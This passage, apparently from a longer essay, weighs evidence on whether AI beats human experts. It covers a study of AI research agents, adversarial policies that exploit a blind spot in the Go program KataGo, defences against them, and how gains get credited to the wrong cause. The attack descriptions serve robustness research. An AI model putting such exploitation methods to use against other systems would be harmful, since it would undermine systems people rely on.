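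Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues chose this method because anonymous review also has problems. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

Repeating one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures. The study doesn't cover GPT-6 Astra or other models released later, but it is recent evidence that people's judgement was still better on these questions.

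Kirgis and colleagues contrast this with automatically scored AI research tasks. On some of those, such as speeding up the training of a small language model, agents have beaten human experts. That fits the account of how models get past the imitation ceiling, since an agent can try thousands of changes if a program measures which ones helped. In the study, no program could check whether the agents' question was worth pursuing or their evidence was convincing. But the projects were also longer and less familiar than the scored tasks, so the missing score may not be the only reason for the failure.

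### Superhuman Go programs and weak opponents

Even in Go, where the score is clearest, a program can perform very well on average and still have a large weakness. KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program, and it learns by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing that went into KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

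Amateurs easily beat this opponent, but it beats KataGo by steering the game towards positions in which a large ring of KataGo's stones is about to be captured, a danger that people find easy to see and KataGo overlooks. Human experts have learned to beat KataGo in the same way. KataGo still lost 72% of games even when it examined 10 million continuations before each move. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that several other superhuman programs have the same weakness.

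KataGo's developers then added such positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the retrained KataGo and two defences of their own. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer. The table gives the share of games that newly trained attackers won. The second row is from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research.

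| Program | Continuations examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo without defences | 4,096 | 97% |
| Extra positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096, then 65,536 | 65%, then 27% |
| Extra positions in training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers differ from row to row, so the table doesn't rank the defences precisely. All the programs examined far more than 64 continuations, the number at which Tseng and colleagues consider KataGo superhuman. Training protected KataGo against attacks it had already met and made new ones harder to find. One new attacker beat the program from the nine-round defence in 81% of games when the program examined 512 continuations, but in only 4% when it examined 4,096. Still, attackers kept finding variations that look almost the same to people but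 that the program didn't recognise.

A post titled *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that a program isn't superhuman if strong players can reliably beat it. Whether that is right depends on how skill is measured. KataGo is far better than any person against opponents who simply try to play well, but it does worse than a competent amateur when judged by its worst result against someone who has studied its weaknesses. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists attacks on these weaknesses among the known imperfections of programs trained like KataGo.

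KataGo trained against copies of itself, which had the same blind spot and so never exploited it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that this caused the weakness. A language model trained on problems with checkable answers could have similar gaps that its practice problems never expose.

### Crediting weaker assumptions

Even when a system beats people, that doesn't show that weak built-in assumptions were the reason. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra's abilities to a combination of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI also lets models run Python code and use up to a million tokens per problem. Astra therefore differs from the models of 2025 in several ways, and OpenAI hasn't published enough to show how much each difference contributed.

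There is also no sign that its built-in assumptions are much weaker than those of its predecessors, which were already highly flexible. If they are about the same, they can't explain why the best score rose from 5% to 97.6% in little more than a year. A supporter of Sutton would answer that flexible networks could use the extra computing and training, while more rigid ones would have levelled off. That may well be true, but these scores can't test it, because none of them comes from a rigid network given the same resources.

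KataGo is an awkward example for the popular argument because it has more knowledge of Go built in than AlphaZero had. Wang and colleagues mention an input that marks which stones a player could capture in a ladder, the pattern AlphaGo Zero learned late. The network also learns to predict extra things, such as who will own each point on the board. With these and other changes, KataGo learned with orders of magnitude less data and computing than ELF OpenGo, an earlier program in the style of AlphaZero. But some of the changes were general improvements to training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the value of Go knowledge either.

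A comparison can easily credit the wrong cause. Suppose two learners get these invented scores on a task where the best people score 90%.

| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Structured learner | 60% | 70% |
| Flexible learner | 40% | 80% |

With equal budgets, the flexible learner is 20 percentage points behind the structured one on the small budget and 10 points ahead on the large one. Its advantage looks like 20 points if last year's structured learner on the small budget is compared with this year's flexible learner on the large one. Readers need all four results to see that weak assumptions help only at scale, and the human score to see that neither learner has beaten people. If both learners then practised against an automatic score and rose above 95%, they would have beaten people because of the practice, not because of their assumptions.

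In a controlled experiment, researchers would train both learners on the same data and practice tasks with the same tools, and change only the assumption being tested. They would have to tune each learner equally carefully at several scales, since poor tuning can look like a worse exponent, and fit each learner's loss floor separately. For the comparison with people, the best available experts should attempt the same new problems with the same information and tools, in a stated amount of time. Some of the tests should come from opponents looking for weaknesses. At the scale of a commercial model, the company would have to pay for several enormous training runs and would expect some of them to fail.

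Tseng and colleagues' transformer comes closer to such an experiment than any commercial model. They trained it much as KataGo was trained and changed mainly the network, replacing convolution with a design that has fewer hard assumptions about the board. They estimate that the transformer played at the level of top humans when it examined 32,768 continuations per move. It won two of three games against professionals. But it was slower to train than a convolutional network and weaker with the same amount of search.

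However, the transformer trained for 563 GPU-days, while the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked trained for more than 15,000. Tseng and colleagues didn't measure how the transformer's strength grew with scale, and it might have overtaken the convolutional network with much more training. Even without overtaking it, the transformer played at the level of top professionals, which convolutional programs had passed years earlier. Both kinds of program practiced against themselves, with the result of each game as the score.
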